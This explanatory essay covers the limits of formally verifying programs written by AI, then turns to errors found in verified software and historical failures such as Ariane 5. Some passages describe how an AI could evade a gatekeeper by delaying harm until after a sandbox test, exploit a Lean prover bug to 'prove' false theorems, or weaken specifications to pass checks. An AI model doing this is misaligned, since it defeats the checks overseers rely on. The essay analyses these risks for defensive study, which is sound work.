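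Since cooperating subjects can always do this, the direction of a take or grant right doesn't matter. If everything in the system is a subject, *a* can obtain a right over *b* exactly when a chain of take and grant rights, pointing either way, links *a* to a subject that already has that right. Testing for such a chain takes time proportional to the size of the system. The test works even though subjects can create new subjects without limit, because whatever a subject creates belongs to that subject's group, and no rule links separate groups. The condition is more complicated when there are passive objects such as files, but the test still takes linear time. Snyder also gives a linear-time test for theft, in which someone acquires a right although none of its original owners grants it.

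A system can pass all these tests and still leak secret information. Joe can't pass on the right to read Data, but he can copy its contents into his own file and let everyone read that. The tests track rights, while Sam presumably cares about the information. Bishop added rules to the take-grant model to track where information can flow. He also distinguishes a "safe" model from a "secure" system, which must implement such a model correctly.

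### What a checker can confirm

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, returned to the question with AI in mind. An AI assistant writes programs, and a gatekeeper has to decide from the code alone whether each may run. The gatekeeper uses a *rulebook*, a method that backs every verdict with evidence that a machine can check in a finite time. Pérez-Acle asks which verdicts such a rulebook can reach for three kinds of rule:

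| Rule | Can a rulebook confirm every violation? | Can it confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Publish the same output whatever the secret is | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

If a program takes a forbidden action, the number of steps it took to get there is evidence that anyone can check by running the program that far. If a rulebook could also confirm every case of compliance, the gatekeeper could search for evidence of violation and of compliance at the same time, and one search would always succeed. This would decide the harm question for every program, including HaltHarm, which is impossible.

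Confidentiality is harder to check because it involves comparing two runs. Consider a program that publishes a 0 immediately if the secret is 0. If the secret is 1, it first runs some machine M and publishes the 0 only if M stops. If M never stops, only the first run publishes anything, so the program leaks the secret. But an observer who sees no output can't tell whether output is still coming. For the rule about answering requests, no finite record can show that a program will answer the next request, or that a late answer will never come.

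Undecidability theorems limit what a single method can do for all programs. Pérez-Acle gives the example of a program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. Nobody can currently certify that program. A similar program based on the Riemann hypothesis would have been just as hard to certify until November 2026, when the hypothesis was proved. That proof also shows that the program is harmless.

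A rulebook is *sound* if it never approves a program that breaks the rule. Pérez-Acle shows how to write, for any sound rulebook, a safe program of about the same length that the rulebook does not approve. The program searches for evidence by which the rulebook would certify *that very program* as safe, and performs the forbidden action if it finds any. If such evidence existed, the rulebook would have approved a program that breaks the rule, so a sound rulebook contains none. The search therefore never succeeds, and the program is safe but uncertified. If the rulebook's checking procedure is *n* bits long, the program is *n* bits plus a constant. The constant can be large. When Pérez-Acle built such programs for four simple checkers of 64 to 409 characters, each needed about 940 characters of extra code.

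Real systems often limit how long a program may run, so the question becomes whether it does anything forbidden within its first T steps. Running it for T steps in an isolated environment, or *sandbox*, always answers this. Pérez-Acle proved that any checker that is always right, even one that reads the code instead of running it, must spend close to T steps on some programs. A faster checker is wrong about a program that runs the checker on its own code and then uses the remaining steps to do the opposite of what the checker predicts. Pérez-Acle tried this against eight checkers with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. Only the checker that ran the program for the full T steps was always right, and one that ran it for T/2 steps was wrong every time.

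Such programs are contrived, so Pérez-Acle also tested 2.2 million random ones, of 4 to 24 instructions. About 1.6% were unsafe, and most of those misbehaved almost immediately. An 8-step test missed none of the unsafe programs with 4 instructions, but 30.2% of those with 24. A 32-step test missed at most 0.2% of the unsafe programs of any given length. A 64-step test missed two programs in total, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none.

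This suggests that undecidability seldom matters for programs nobody designed to cause trouble. But random strings of instructions are not much like the programs people or AI systems write, and Pérez-Acle excluded random programs whose behaviour could not be determined, which may include some that misbehave very late. An AI that wanted to get a harmful program past the gatekeeper would also not choose one at random. It could use the obvious trick of delaying the harm until after the test, which needs no self-reference.

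### Two broader claims about AI

In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) claims a limit on verifying single outputs of an AI system, not just whole programs. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of bits is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Hasan represents an AI's input, its output and the policy it should follow as one string *x*. The main theorem is that, for large enough *n*, no sound formal theory can prove the combined statement "*x* complies with the policy and has complexity greater than *n*". Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above a given complexity.

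The theorem is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Gregory Chaitin had already shown that the second half of the statement is unprovable by itself. If a theory could prove, for some large *n*, that a particular string has complexity greater than *n*, then a short program could search the theory's proofs for the first such proof and print its string. That program would need only enough bits to describe the theory and *n*, which is far fewer than *n* bits, so the string's complexity could not be greater than *n*. Adding "complies with the policy" to an unprovable statement leaves it unprovable, whatever the policy is.

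A verifier can certify that a case complies without proving that the case is complex. Suppose the policy is that a car must stay below 50 km/h. However complex the camera images in *x* are, the verifier only has to compare the car's speed with 50, so it can certify every compliant case, contrary to Hasan's conclusion. Hasan recommends that AI systems attach a proof to each output instead of relying on a general verifier. That may be good engineering, but the theorem doesn't support it. Hasan's definition of verification counts a case as certified if any proof exists in the theory, so if the conclusion were true, there would be no proof to attach.

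Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, argue that no AI system can be safe, trusted and an artificial general intelligence (AGI) all at once. Their proof uses a program much like Pérez-Acle's. In the simplest version, the AI system A always finishes and always gives the same answer to the same question:

```
P:
    if A(P) = "P stops":  loop for ever
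    otherwise:            stop
```

If A answered that P stops, P would loop forever and the answer would be false. So if A never gives false answers, it can't give that one, and P stops. People who trust A can follow this reasoning and conclude that P stops, but A can only answer "don't know" or something equally unhelpful.

Whether this matters depends on three definitions. A system is "safe" if it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer. A system that declined every question would therefore be safe, and so would one that gave accurate instructions for making a poison. "Trusted" means that people *assume* the system is safe, for whatever reason. An "AGI" must have some chance of solving every problem that a person can provably solve, so one such problem that it has no chance of solving disqualifies it. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, the published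 version by Panigrahy and Sharan, changes "AGI" to "human-level reasoning" and "safe" to "accurate", which is a much better name for the property they define.

The human proof also assumes that A is accurate. Without that assumption, people can prove only that *if* A is accurate, then P stops, and nothing in the argument prevents A from proving that too. If people are wrong to trust A, their proof fails and P may run forever. The gap also has little to do with the difference between people and machines. One could write a program that put the same question to Alice and did the opposite of what she predicted. Alice could not correctly predict that it would stop, but Bob, who trusts Alice, could. In the same way, a second AI that trusted A could predict that P stops.

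Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that human reasoning is also fallible, and that an accurate system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They extend the result to the question of whether a program ever enters a harmful state, and point out that retraining A to handle P doesn't help, because there would be another program that the new system can't handle. These points are correct, but the proof only shows that A can't solve problems built around A. It doesn't rule out proving that A itself, or a program A has written, is safe in the ordinary sense.

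### Checkers that may answer "don't know"

None of these theorems applies to a checker that doesn't have to give a verdict on every program. Such a checker can approve the programs it can prove safe and reject or set aside the rest. It never approves a harmful program, but it fails to approve some harmless ones.

Harrison and colleagues hoped to find a test for access rules like the LR(*k*) test for grammars. The grammar of a programming language is *ambiguous* if some line of code can be read in two ways. No algorithm can decide for every grammar whether it is ambiguous, but the LR(*k*) test can show that many grammars are unambiguous. A grammar that fails the test may or may not be ambiguous. This has not been much of a problem, because designers can choose grammars that pass, and most programming languages have one. Harrison and colleagues could not find a similar test for access rules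 that covered realistic systems.

Pérez-Acle describes two checkers of this kind for programs. One is a verifier for eBPF programs, small extensions that run inside an operating system's kernel (its most privileged part). It admits only extensions that it can prove safe. If it rejects a harmless extension, the programmer can rewrite the extension to make it easier to analyse. The other checker is used in *proof-carrying code*, where every program comes with a proof of its safety. The supplier does the hard work of finding the proof, and the recipient only has to check it. If the supplier can't find one, the recipient doesn't run the program.

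The harm from rejecting safe programs depends on the checker and on which programs people need. The crudest way to prevent a forbidden action is to reject any program that contains the instruction for it. Pérez-Acle applied this rule to every possible program of a very simple type. It accepted 71.9% of the safe programs with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five. In another simple language, a more careful set of methods certified 98.2% of all programs with up to four instructions and made no errors.

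In practice, a checker needs to accept the programs that people want to run. Pérez-Acle's condition is that it must accept every program it is obliged to admit and no program that is forbidden, and it may accept or reject the rest. This condition is easy to meet for some purposes. For example, if people only need programs that load a number and return it, a glance at the code is enough. For a general-purpose AI, nobody has yet described the set of programs that would have to be accepted, let alone a checker that accepts them.

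### State explosion

Strictly speaking, the undecidability of the halting problem doesn't apply to real computers, because their memory is finite. A machine with *m* bits of memory has at most 2^*m* states. If its program runs for 2^*m* steps without new input and does no harm, it has returned to an earlier state and will repeat itself forever. So an algorithm can always decide whether such a program is safe by running it for that many steps, but for most machines that would take far longer than the age of the universe.

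The number of states multiplies with each part added to a system, a difficulty known as *state explosion*. Ten components with 100 states each have 100^10 joint states, or 10^20. Access matrices grow in the same way. If no command creates anything, the matrix has a fixed size, and an algorithm can decide safety by checking every matrix that users can reach. But with ten users, 90 files and four rights, the matrix has ten rows and 100 columns (since users are objects too), which gives 4,000 places where a right is either present or absent. There are 2^4000 possible matrices, more than 10^1204.

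A cleverer algorithm might avoid going through them all, but there are limits to how much work it can avoid. Harrison and colleagues proved that deciding safety without creation is *PSPACE-complete*, meaning it is as hard as any problem that an algorithm can solve with a reasonable (polynomial) amount of memory. They thought this probably implied exponential time, though nobody had proved it. For programs, Pérez-Acle's result about time limits does prove that any checker that is always right about programs with *m* bits of memory must take on the order of 2^*m* steps on some of them. The proof uses a program that does the opposite of what the checker predicts. It doesn't rely on any unproved conjecture about hard problems, so it is unaffected by the refutation of one such conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, in October 2026. The checker also needs at least roughly as much memory as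 the programs it judges.

Even here, the limit applies to the method that has to handle every case. Panigrahy and Sharan consider a network of T points, described by a short program, and ask whether there is a route from one given point to another. For any accurate system, they construct a network on which the system has to work for nearly T steps or answer "don't know". Yet anyone who assumes the system is accurate can prove, with a proof of fixed short length, that there is no route. The proof that the 300-bit counter never reaches an odd number is also short, and it doesn't need that assumption.

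## Where do errors turn up in formally verified software?

In 2009 researchers in Sydney finished a machine-checked proof about seL4, a *microkernel*. A microkernel does only the jobs that need an operating system's highest privileges, such as sharing out memory and passing messages between programs, and stays small by leaving the rest to ordinary programs. Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *seL4*, reported 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The proof took about 20 person-years, including work on new proof tools. It shows that the C code does what its formal specification describes and nothing more, which rules out whole classes of common mistakes, such as writing past the end of a block of memory.

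The seL4 project has since extended the proof to cover the machine code that the compiler produces for some processors, so the proof no longer assumes that the compiler is correct on those processors. The team has also proved that the specification enforces security, meaning that on a correctly configured system, a program cannot change another program's data, read its secrets or cut off its resources without authorization. Not every version of the kernel has all of these proofs.

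According to the project, nobody has found a functional error in the verified code (now about 10,000 lines) since 2009, although the developers run hundreds of tests on every change and people have used the kernel for over a decade. In the same period, small defects have turned up in every kind of unverified code in the kernel, and others in versions that have no proof, such as the one for several processor cores. The project is reporting on its own work, but it is comparing parts of one kernel with the same developers, so skill or care probably explains little of the difference. However, some of the unverified code may be harder to get right because it deals directly with hardware.

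seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the proofs take for granted. About 340 lines of assembly code (in the version for ARM processors) and 1,200 lines of start-up code must be correct. The hardware must work as its manual describes. Devices that can write to memory without going through the processor must not overwrite the kernel. One assumption concerns the proof's own reasoning. The team assumes that memory behaves normally while the kernel runs, and justifies this by proving a list of conditions, but no machine has checked that the list is complete. The confidentiality proof also assumes that the hardware model includes every channel through which information could leak, and the project states openly that this is false.

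### Timing and the processor

In January 2018, researchers disclosed *Meltdown* and *Spectre*, two flaws that affected most of the world's computers. To save time, a processor guesses which instructions will come next and carries them out early, then discards the results if it guessed wrong. But the discarded instructions leave traces in the *cache*, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. For example, the instructions might read a secret number and then load the entry at that position in a table, which leaves the entry in the cache. An attacker can then work out the number by timing a read of every entry and noting the position of the one that is unusually fast.

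Trustworthy Systems' *Crisis*, a post by the group behind seL4, reported that the kernel was vulnerable to both Meltdown and Spectre. The group was preparing a patch for Meltdown and expected it to slow seL4 more than it would a conventional kernel, because a microkernel switches between programs' memory more often.

No theorem about seL4 turned out to be false. Its confidentiality proof covers *storage channels*, in which one program reads data that another has left behind. Meltdown and Spectre use *timing channels*, in which a program learns something from how long an operation takes. The proof doesn't cover these because its hardware model leaves out time. A footnote in *Time Protection* (2018) explains that even for storage channels, the proof covers only the parts of the machine that the kernel touches.

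Heiser, Murray and Klein (2020), in *Towards Provable Timing-Channel Prevention*, argue that proofs about timing don't require knowing exactly how long each instruction takes, which manufacturers don't publish. If two programs never share hardware that affects speed, neither can influence the other's timing. The kernel can divide the larger caches between programs. It can wipe the smaller ones whenever it switches programs, then wait until a fixed time has passed so that the length of the wipe reveals nothing. A proof that the kernel always does this looks much like the team's existing proofs.

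The hardware was the obstacle because every mainstream processor that Heiser and colleagues examined had some state that the kernel could not wipe completely. Adding a complete wipe to an open-source processor was easy and took few resources. As of June 2026, the proof of time protection for seL4 was still under way (Sison, 2026, *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4*).

### Three searches for errors

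Outsiders have also looked for errors in verified software. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) wrote Csmith, a program that generates random C programs, and reported the results in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their outputs. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested both crashed and silently produced wrong code.

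One of these compilers was CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof that the assembly code it generates behaves the same as the C program. Yang and colleagues found errors in its unverified parts but none in its middle stages, which optimize the program. All the other compilers had bugs in those stages. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to cover some of the code that had failed. Csmith tested the resulting version for about six years of processor time and found no case where it generated wrong code.

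Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In a distributed system, several computers keep copies of the same data and follow a protocol to keep the copies consistent when machines crash or messages go missing. They read the code and specifications, simulated network and disk faults, and checked whether bugs from one system also occurred in the others. In more than eight months they found 16 bugs:

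| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network, disk and users | 11 | Verdi erased its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool reported that a program was correct when the prover had crashed |
| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet's specification let a server carry out the same request twice |
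| Verified protocols | 0 | |

For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues sampled a year of bug reports from four unverified systems, three of them mature and widely used. Of the 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, with at least one in each system. The researchers warn against comparing the totals with those for the verified systems, because the unverified systems have far more features and users. But they had searched specifically for protocol bugs in the verified systems and found none, which is still impressive.

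The most recent search, in April 2026, looked for errors in software written by AI. Ten AI agents had produced lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib, in the language Lean, and had proved that compressing any data of less than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attack on lean-zip by a Claude agent. The proofs and documentation were removed first so that nothing would reveal that the code was verified. The agent ran 16 *fuzzers*, programs that feed software malformed inputs, for about 19 hours. In 105,823,818 runs, it found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. It found one in Lean's runtime, and a crash in the part of lean-zip that reads archive files, which had no proofs.

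The fuzzing tested for crashes and memory errors but did not check whether files were unchanged after compression and decompression. The Lean language already prevents most memory errors, so the result is probably stronger evidence about Lean than about the theorem on compression.

Verified code is in a sense free of errors by definition, because if the proof is valid and its assumptions hold, any failure must have its cause elsewhere. But nobody could have been certain beforehand that the proofs would be valid, and it was not obvious that the bugs would be so concentrated. Fonseca and colleagues found the distributed systems' bugs at the verification boundary, in parts that were typically only a few hundred lines long, but they did not search the operating system or the hardware.

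They also suggest why proofs work so well. In ordinary software, one mistake in the code is enough to cause a failure, but a verified component fails only if the code has a mistake and a second mistake, in the specification or the prover, happens to hide it.

### Connecting code

Errors can turn up in unverified connecting code. The early errors in the verified C compiler CompCert were in the unverified stage that reads a program and determines its meaning. One test program compared −1 with a value that was always 0 or 1. The comparison should have used signed numbers, but CompCert treated −1 as an unsigned 32-bit number, 4,294,967,295, which made it the larger value.

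Later errors were mostly at the other end of the compiler, in the unverified code that turns CompCert's internal instructions into assembly text. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, reviewed the code and its past bug fixes. They found no problems in the verified parts. But a variant of CompCert had printed the instruction "nand" as "and", which gives the opposite result, and CompCert itself had silently generated wrong code for copying blocks of memory on four processor families. Such bugs survived because they affected rare instructions or unusual combinations of registers (a processor's small internal stores), and nobody had tested every case. Monniaux and Boulmé remark that academics have put much effort into removing other parts of the trusted computing base, where nobody had found any bugs.

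In the distributed systems, the connecting code often broke an assumption of the proof. Chapar's algorithms assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by a method that can lose or duplicate messages. If an old update arrived twice, the second copy could overwrite newer data. Verdi assumed that a single read from the network would return a whole request. When only part of a request had arrived, the server crashed trying to interpret the fragment. IronFleet had the fewest unverified components and no bugs of this kind.

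Some failures occurred because the computer ran out of a resource that the proof had treated as unlimited. When a Verdi server falls behind, the leading server makes a list of the requests it missed. The verified function that builds this list calls itself once for every item, using more memory each time. If a server had missed more than 500,000 requests, the leader ran out of this memory and crashed. Another server would then take over as leader and could crash in the same way, until the whole system was down. Fonseca and colleagues count this among the 11 bugs in connecting code because the proof didn't cover memory use, although the crash occurred in verified code.

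The error in Lean's runtime was an overflow like the one in binary search. When a program requests *n* bytes, the runtime adds 24 bytes for its own records. If *n* is 2^64 − 1, the largest possible value, the sum wraps round to 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes, and the program can write far beyond them. A 156-byte ZIP file with an enormous stated data size could trigger the fault through lean-zip. The fault was present in every version of Lean 4 up to that time, so it affected many other programs too. The archive reader crashed for a simpler reason: it tried to reserve as much memory as the size stated in the file, without checking whether the file was really that large.

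### Specifications and unchecked proofs

*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports 13 vulnerabilities in two cryptographic libraries, libcrux and hpke-rs, from the company Cryspen (which Kobeissi calls CE Labs). Nine were in unverified code. One of these caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Another was a counter that could overflow and return to zero, so that the library would reuse numbers that are supposed to be used only once. The other four were in specifications and proofs that were supposed to be verified, so this case fits less well with the pattern so far, in which errors cluster just outside the verified code.

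The two sides were not always discussing the same bugs, so the dates matter. Kobeissi first submitted the paper on 5 February 2026. On 12 February Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, wrote in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026) that nobody had yet found a bug in libcrux's verified code. Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software, responded with *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code*, which describes three of the four errors in verified material. The count of 13 comes from a later, heavily rewritten version of Kobeissi's paper, last revised on 25 June.

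Two of the errors were in the formal specification of ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on secret keys that is meant to resist quantum computers. One step multiplies a number by 3,329 and divides it by 2^*d*, rounding to the nearest whole number. The usual way to round is to add half the divisor, here 2^(*d* − 1), before dividing. The specification instead added 1,664, the right amount for a neighbouring step that divides by 3,329. When *d* is 1 and the input is 0, the answer should be 0, but the specification gave 832. Elsewhere, the specification added two lists of numbers without first converting them to the same representation.

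The program that people ran got both steps right, but the specification was wrong, so a complete proof that they agreed would have been impossible. Trying to finish one would have exposed both errors, but the build settings made the prover accept the relevant part without checking it. The third error was a false statement, within a proof, that certain values between 0 and 4,095 would always fit into a single bit. By default, the build accepted this file's proofs unchecked too, although the project's documentation listed the file as fully verified. Symbolic Software found no automated check in the project that ever turned on full verification for such files.

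Bhargavan had acknowledged that not all of libcrux was verified, that users also had to trust the compiler, the prover and the system libraries, and that there had been two recent bugs in unverified code, one of which he had introduced. But he also wrote that every change had to pass verification of all the code before Cryspen accepted it, which is hard to reconcile with these build settings. Neither side is neutral, since Symbolic Software sells security audits and the two companies had fallen out over the first report, but the errors are easy to confirm from the code that Symbolic Software quotes.

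These three errors are only a partial exception to the pattern, because they were in what Cryspen presented as verified but nobody had finished checking the proofs. Bhargavan mentions a clearer exception in HACL*, an older library with 245,000 lines of verified source code. Twice in nine years, the team found an error in a specification they had been verifying the code against, and had to change the code as well as the proofs. More often, users found bugs in about 1,800 lines of unverified supporting code.

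A wrong specification can also be harmless until someone changes the program. Several of CompCert's specifications omitted some registers that an operation overwrites. No wrong code seems to have resulted, because the compiler never kept anything it needed in those registers. But Monniaux and Boulmé point out that someone could have added a standard optimization, proved it correct, and ended up with a compiler that produced wrong code.

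IronFleet's specification allowed a server to carry out a request twice, but this was similarly harmless because the server filtered out duplicates. When Fonseca and colleagues disabled the filter by changing seven lines, the program still passed verification. The developers replied that they did not consider this a bug because they had never meant the specification to cover duplicates, though a user whose payment went through twice might consider it one.

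### Errors in the proof tools

Two of the bugs in IronFleet's tools combined so that any program could pass verification. The package contained a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, so the prover crashed as soon as it started. The verifier then printed two messages, first that it had found no errors in the program and then that the prover had died. The build tool stopped reading after the first message and reported success, even for a program that asserted "false".

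Errors don't usually come from the part that reasons about proofs, and they didn't here. Many provers have a small core, or *kernel* (unrelated to an operating system's kernel), that checks every step, so errors in the rest of the prover can't make a false proof pass. Kernels do have bugs. Monniaux and Boulmé cite an estimate that people have found about one critical bug a year in Coq, the prover behind CompCert. They think it very unlikely that someone would run into one by accident, notice nothing strange, and so believe a false theorem.

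*A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a bug that can let a false theorem through even when the kernel works correctly. The bug came to light in September 2026. The company found it while using the AI model GPT-5.6 to try out a new method of reviewing code. Lean had two conflicting versions of an operation that extracts part of a piece of text. When the operation was used to extract one character from a position extremely far past the end, the version that Lean uses for logical reasoning gave an empty text, but the faster compiled version returned the whole original text.

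Normally the difference would not affect proofs, because the kernel uses only the logical version. But some proofs need long calculations that the kernel would carry out slowly. For these, Lean has an optional command, `native_decide`, which compiles the calculation, runs it, and adds the result to the proof as an axiom. Trail of Bits used it to obtain an axiom that the extracted text was not empty, but could also prove from the logical version that the text was empty. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a few lines were enough to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem.

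The error was in the compiled code, which joins the trusted computing base whenever someone uses `native_decide`. The kernel worked correctly, since the theorem does follow from the axioms it was given. The axiom about averages in the Why version of binary search caused the same sort of problem. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and the list for this theorem included an extra axiom from `native_decide`. Lean's developers fixed the memory error within about three hours of the report and the mismatch between the two versions within five days.

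### Proofs written by AI

AI now makes both proofs and attacks much less work to produce. According to a 2026 presentation by the organization that develops Lean, Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist in Singapore, used Claude to help verify part of Move, a programming language for digital contracts. That part stops programs from using the same data in conflicting ways. The project produced 39,000 lines of Lean in 27 working days instead of an estimated five to six months. Claude did the routine cases and repaired broken proofs, while Sergey had to supply the new ideas. In lean-zip, AI agents wrote both the program and its proofs.

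In *Specula*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to write specifications as well. The agents read a system's code and documents, build a simplified mathematical model of it, and write down properties that should always hold. An ordinary program called a model checker then searches the model's possible states for one that violates a property. This method found 249 bugs in 48 open-source systems, and Specula reproduced all of them in the real code. Cheng and colleagues had reported 89 of the bugs to developers, who had confirmed 68. In the team's earlier work, writing a good specification of this kind had taken months.

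When proofs take little effort, developers can extend them to more of the surrounding code. Lean-zip's archive reader and Verdi's backup code had no proofs because people had not thought them worth the effort, but proofs are now easier to produce. Attacks are easier too, which makes this work more urgent, because any code left unproved will get far more scrutiny than before. One person searched lean-zip for a weekend and found a fault in the runtime that everyone using Lean had been trusting.

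But proofs by AI may weaken the protection that Fonseca and colleagues described, in which a mistake in the code gets through only if another mistake hides it. This protection works best when the two mistakes are unlikely to coincide. If the same AI writes the code and the specification, it may misunderstand the task the same way in both. It may also change the specification to make the proof easier. Cheng and colleagues warn that agents sometimes weaken the properties or distort the model of the program to pass a check. To guard against this, Specula requires the model to reproduce recorded runs of the real program, and separately searches it for states that the properties forbid. A model made too loose in order to pass the first check is then more likely to fail the second.

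The same concern applies to proof tools. Monniaux and Boulmé trusted Coq partly because CompCert's developers would not deliberately exploit a bug in it. An AI system that is rewarded for every proof the checker accepts might exploit one, even if nobody intended it to. The Lean bug would have been very useful to such a system, although it would rarely have misled an honest user.

Several programmers have written independent kernels for Lean, so people can check a proof with more than one, and a bug in one kernel is unlikely to be in all of them. Rechecking a proof this way doesn't catch a false axiom, but reading the list of axioms it uses can reveal one. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long, but people can rely on it without reading every line if they read the theorem and its definitions, look through the list of axioms, and make sure that the checker really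 ran.

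## How have systems failed after their safety was proved or argued?

Researchers have searched verified software for errors, and most of those they found were small. In five better-known cases, a system failed after people had argued or proved that all or part of it was safe. Engineers had analysed the Ariane 5 rocket's software, and others had designed safeguards into the Airbus A320's braking logic. NASA had used a model checker on part of a spacecraft's control program. Researchers had published proofs about two security protocols, including one that every protected Wi-Fi network used.

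### Ariane 5

Ariane 5 reused, almost unchanged, an Ariane 4 unit that measured the rocket's orientation and movement. The unit's software converted several numbers from a 64-bit format to 16-bit integers, which can't exceed 32,767, and a number that didn't fit would cause an error. According to the Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the engineers analysed every operation that might fail in this way, found seven variables at risk, and protected four. They left the other three unprotected because they wanted to use no more than 80% of the computer's capacity, and because they had reasoned that these three were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

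One of the three depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity. On Ariane 4 it stayed safely below the limit, so the engineers' conclusion was true of that rocket. But Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the project's partners had agreed to leave its trajectory out of the unit's specification. The Board found no evidence that anyone had used any trajectory data to analyse the unprotected variables, so even for Ariane 4 the engineers seem to have reached the right conclusion without the calculation needed to justify it.

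The designers also assumed that any such error would come from a random hardware fault, so they designed the unit to shut down its processor and let an identical backup take over.

On 4 June 1996, about 37 seconds after the main engine ignited on Ariane 5's first flight, the variable exceeded its limit and the backup unit shut down. The active unit, running the same software, shut down about a twentieth of a second later. It then sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated them as flight data and swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned sharply, broke up and exploded.

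The calculation that failed was meant to align the unit before launch and had no use in flight. On Ariane 4, it ran for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that the launch team could restart the countdown quickly after a late hold, which they did once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and didn't need this feature, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they were reluctant to change software that worked. The calculation failed about ten seconds before it was due to stop.

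The Inquiry Board concluded that a ground test using simulated signals from an Ariane 5 flight could have exposed the fault. The project had planned to include the real units in its simulations of the whole flight, but decided in 1992 to use software substitutes. When investigators ran the unit's software with data from the actual flight, it failed in the same way. The fault resembles the overflow in Bentley's binary search, but the Ariane engineers, unlike Bentley, could have found it by testing.

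### A landing in Warsaw

After an airliner lands, panels on the wings called spoilers rise to destroy the remaining lift, and thrust reversers redirect the engines' thrust forwards. Either can be disastrous in the air, so the A320's software blocks them until sensor readings indicate that the aircraft is on the ground. The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) gives the exact conditions. The reversers could deploy only if the shock absorbers on both main landing gears were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kg on each. The spoilers needed either the same compression or wheels on both sides turning faster than 72 knots. The crew could not override either rule.

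This logic rested on engineering judgement, but it has the same form as Jackson and Zave's turnstile argument. To connect a specification about shock absorbers and wheels to a requirement about whether the aircraft has landed, the designers had to assume that an aircraft will compress both shock absorbers or spin up its wheels soon after landing.

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa A320 approached Warsaw in heavy rain. Other pilots had reported sudden changes in the wind, so the crew added 20 knots to their approach speed, as the airline's manual allowed. The control tower had reported a crosswind from the right, so the crew banked slightly to the right to counter it. But a weather front was crossing the airport, and by touchdown they had a tailwind of 18 knots, over the aircraft's limit of 10.

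The right landing gear touched the runway 770 metres from its start. The left shock absorber did not register as compressed until nine seconds and 755 metres later, because at that speed the wings were still carrying much of the aircraft's weight. The wheel-speed condition wasn't met any sooner, perhaps because the tyres were sliding on a film of water. The spoilers and reversers then deployed, and the wheel brakes, which had their own condition, took effect about four seconds after the left gear registered. The aircraft left the end of the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died.

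The software followed its specification throughout and never deployed the thrust reversers in the air, but it failed to deploy them promptly on the ground, which was also required. Making the test for being on the ground stricter reduces the risk of deployment in the air but makes a delay after landing more likely.

The investigators attributed the accident to the crew's decisions. The crew could see the tailwind on their instruments and could still have abandoned the landing. The report lists two contributing factors: the braking logic and the airline's manual, which did not explain how to calculate the longer landing distance at the higher speed. The investigators estimated that the aircraft needed about 310 metres more runway to stop. That is less than half the distance it covered during the delay caused by the left shock absorber, so the delay probably mattered a great deal.

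Each circumstance was ordinary, and the designers had presumably added the wheel-speed condition with light landings in mind. They needed to foresee a light landing on a very wet runway with one wing low. After the accident, Ladkin's *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams* translated the crew manual's description of the braking system into a formal notation, which helped to expose ambiguities and gaps. This kind of analysis can list the combinations of sensor readings that leave the reversers locked, but someone who knows about landings still has to judge which of those combinations can occur on a runway.

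### Remote Agent

In May 1999 NASA let an AI program called Remote Agent plan and run the activities of a space probe, Deep Space 1, without step-by-step commands from Earth. Two years earlier, during the program's development, a NASA group had examined part of its Executive, the component that carries out plans. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* (Havelund, Lowry and colleagues) describes how the group reduced about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model and used a model checker to search all the model's possible states.

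The search found five errors. One merely wasted time. The other four were *concurrency errors*, which occur only when tasks that run at the same time happen to interrupt each other at the wrong moment. The developers acknowledged that testing would probably not have found them. One of the errors was in a task that repeatedly did the following:

```
if no event has arrived since the last check:
    wait for the next event
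```

If an event arrives after the task checks but before it starts waiting, the task misses it and waits for another. Havelund and colleagues recommended putting both lines in a *critical section*, a stretch of code that other tasks cannot interrupt.

The results covered only the code in the model. The group had also simplified that code by hand, without proving that every error in the original would also appear in the model, so they could not claim that the part they had checked was now free of errors.

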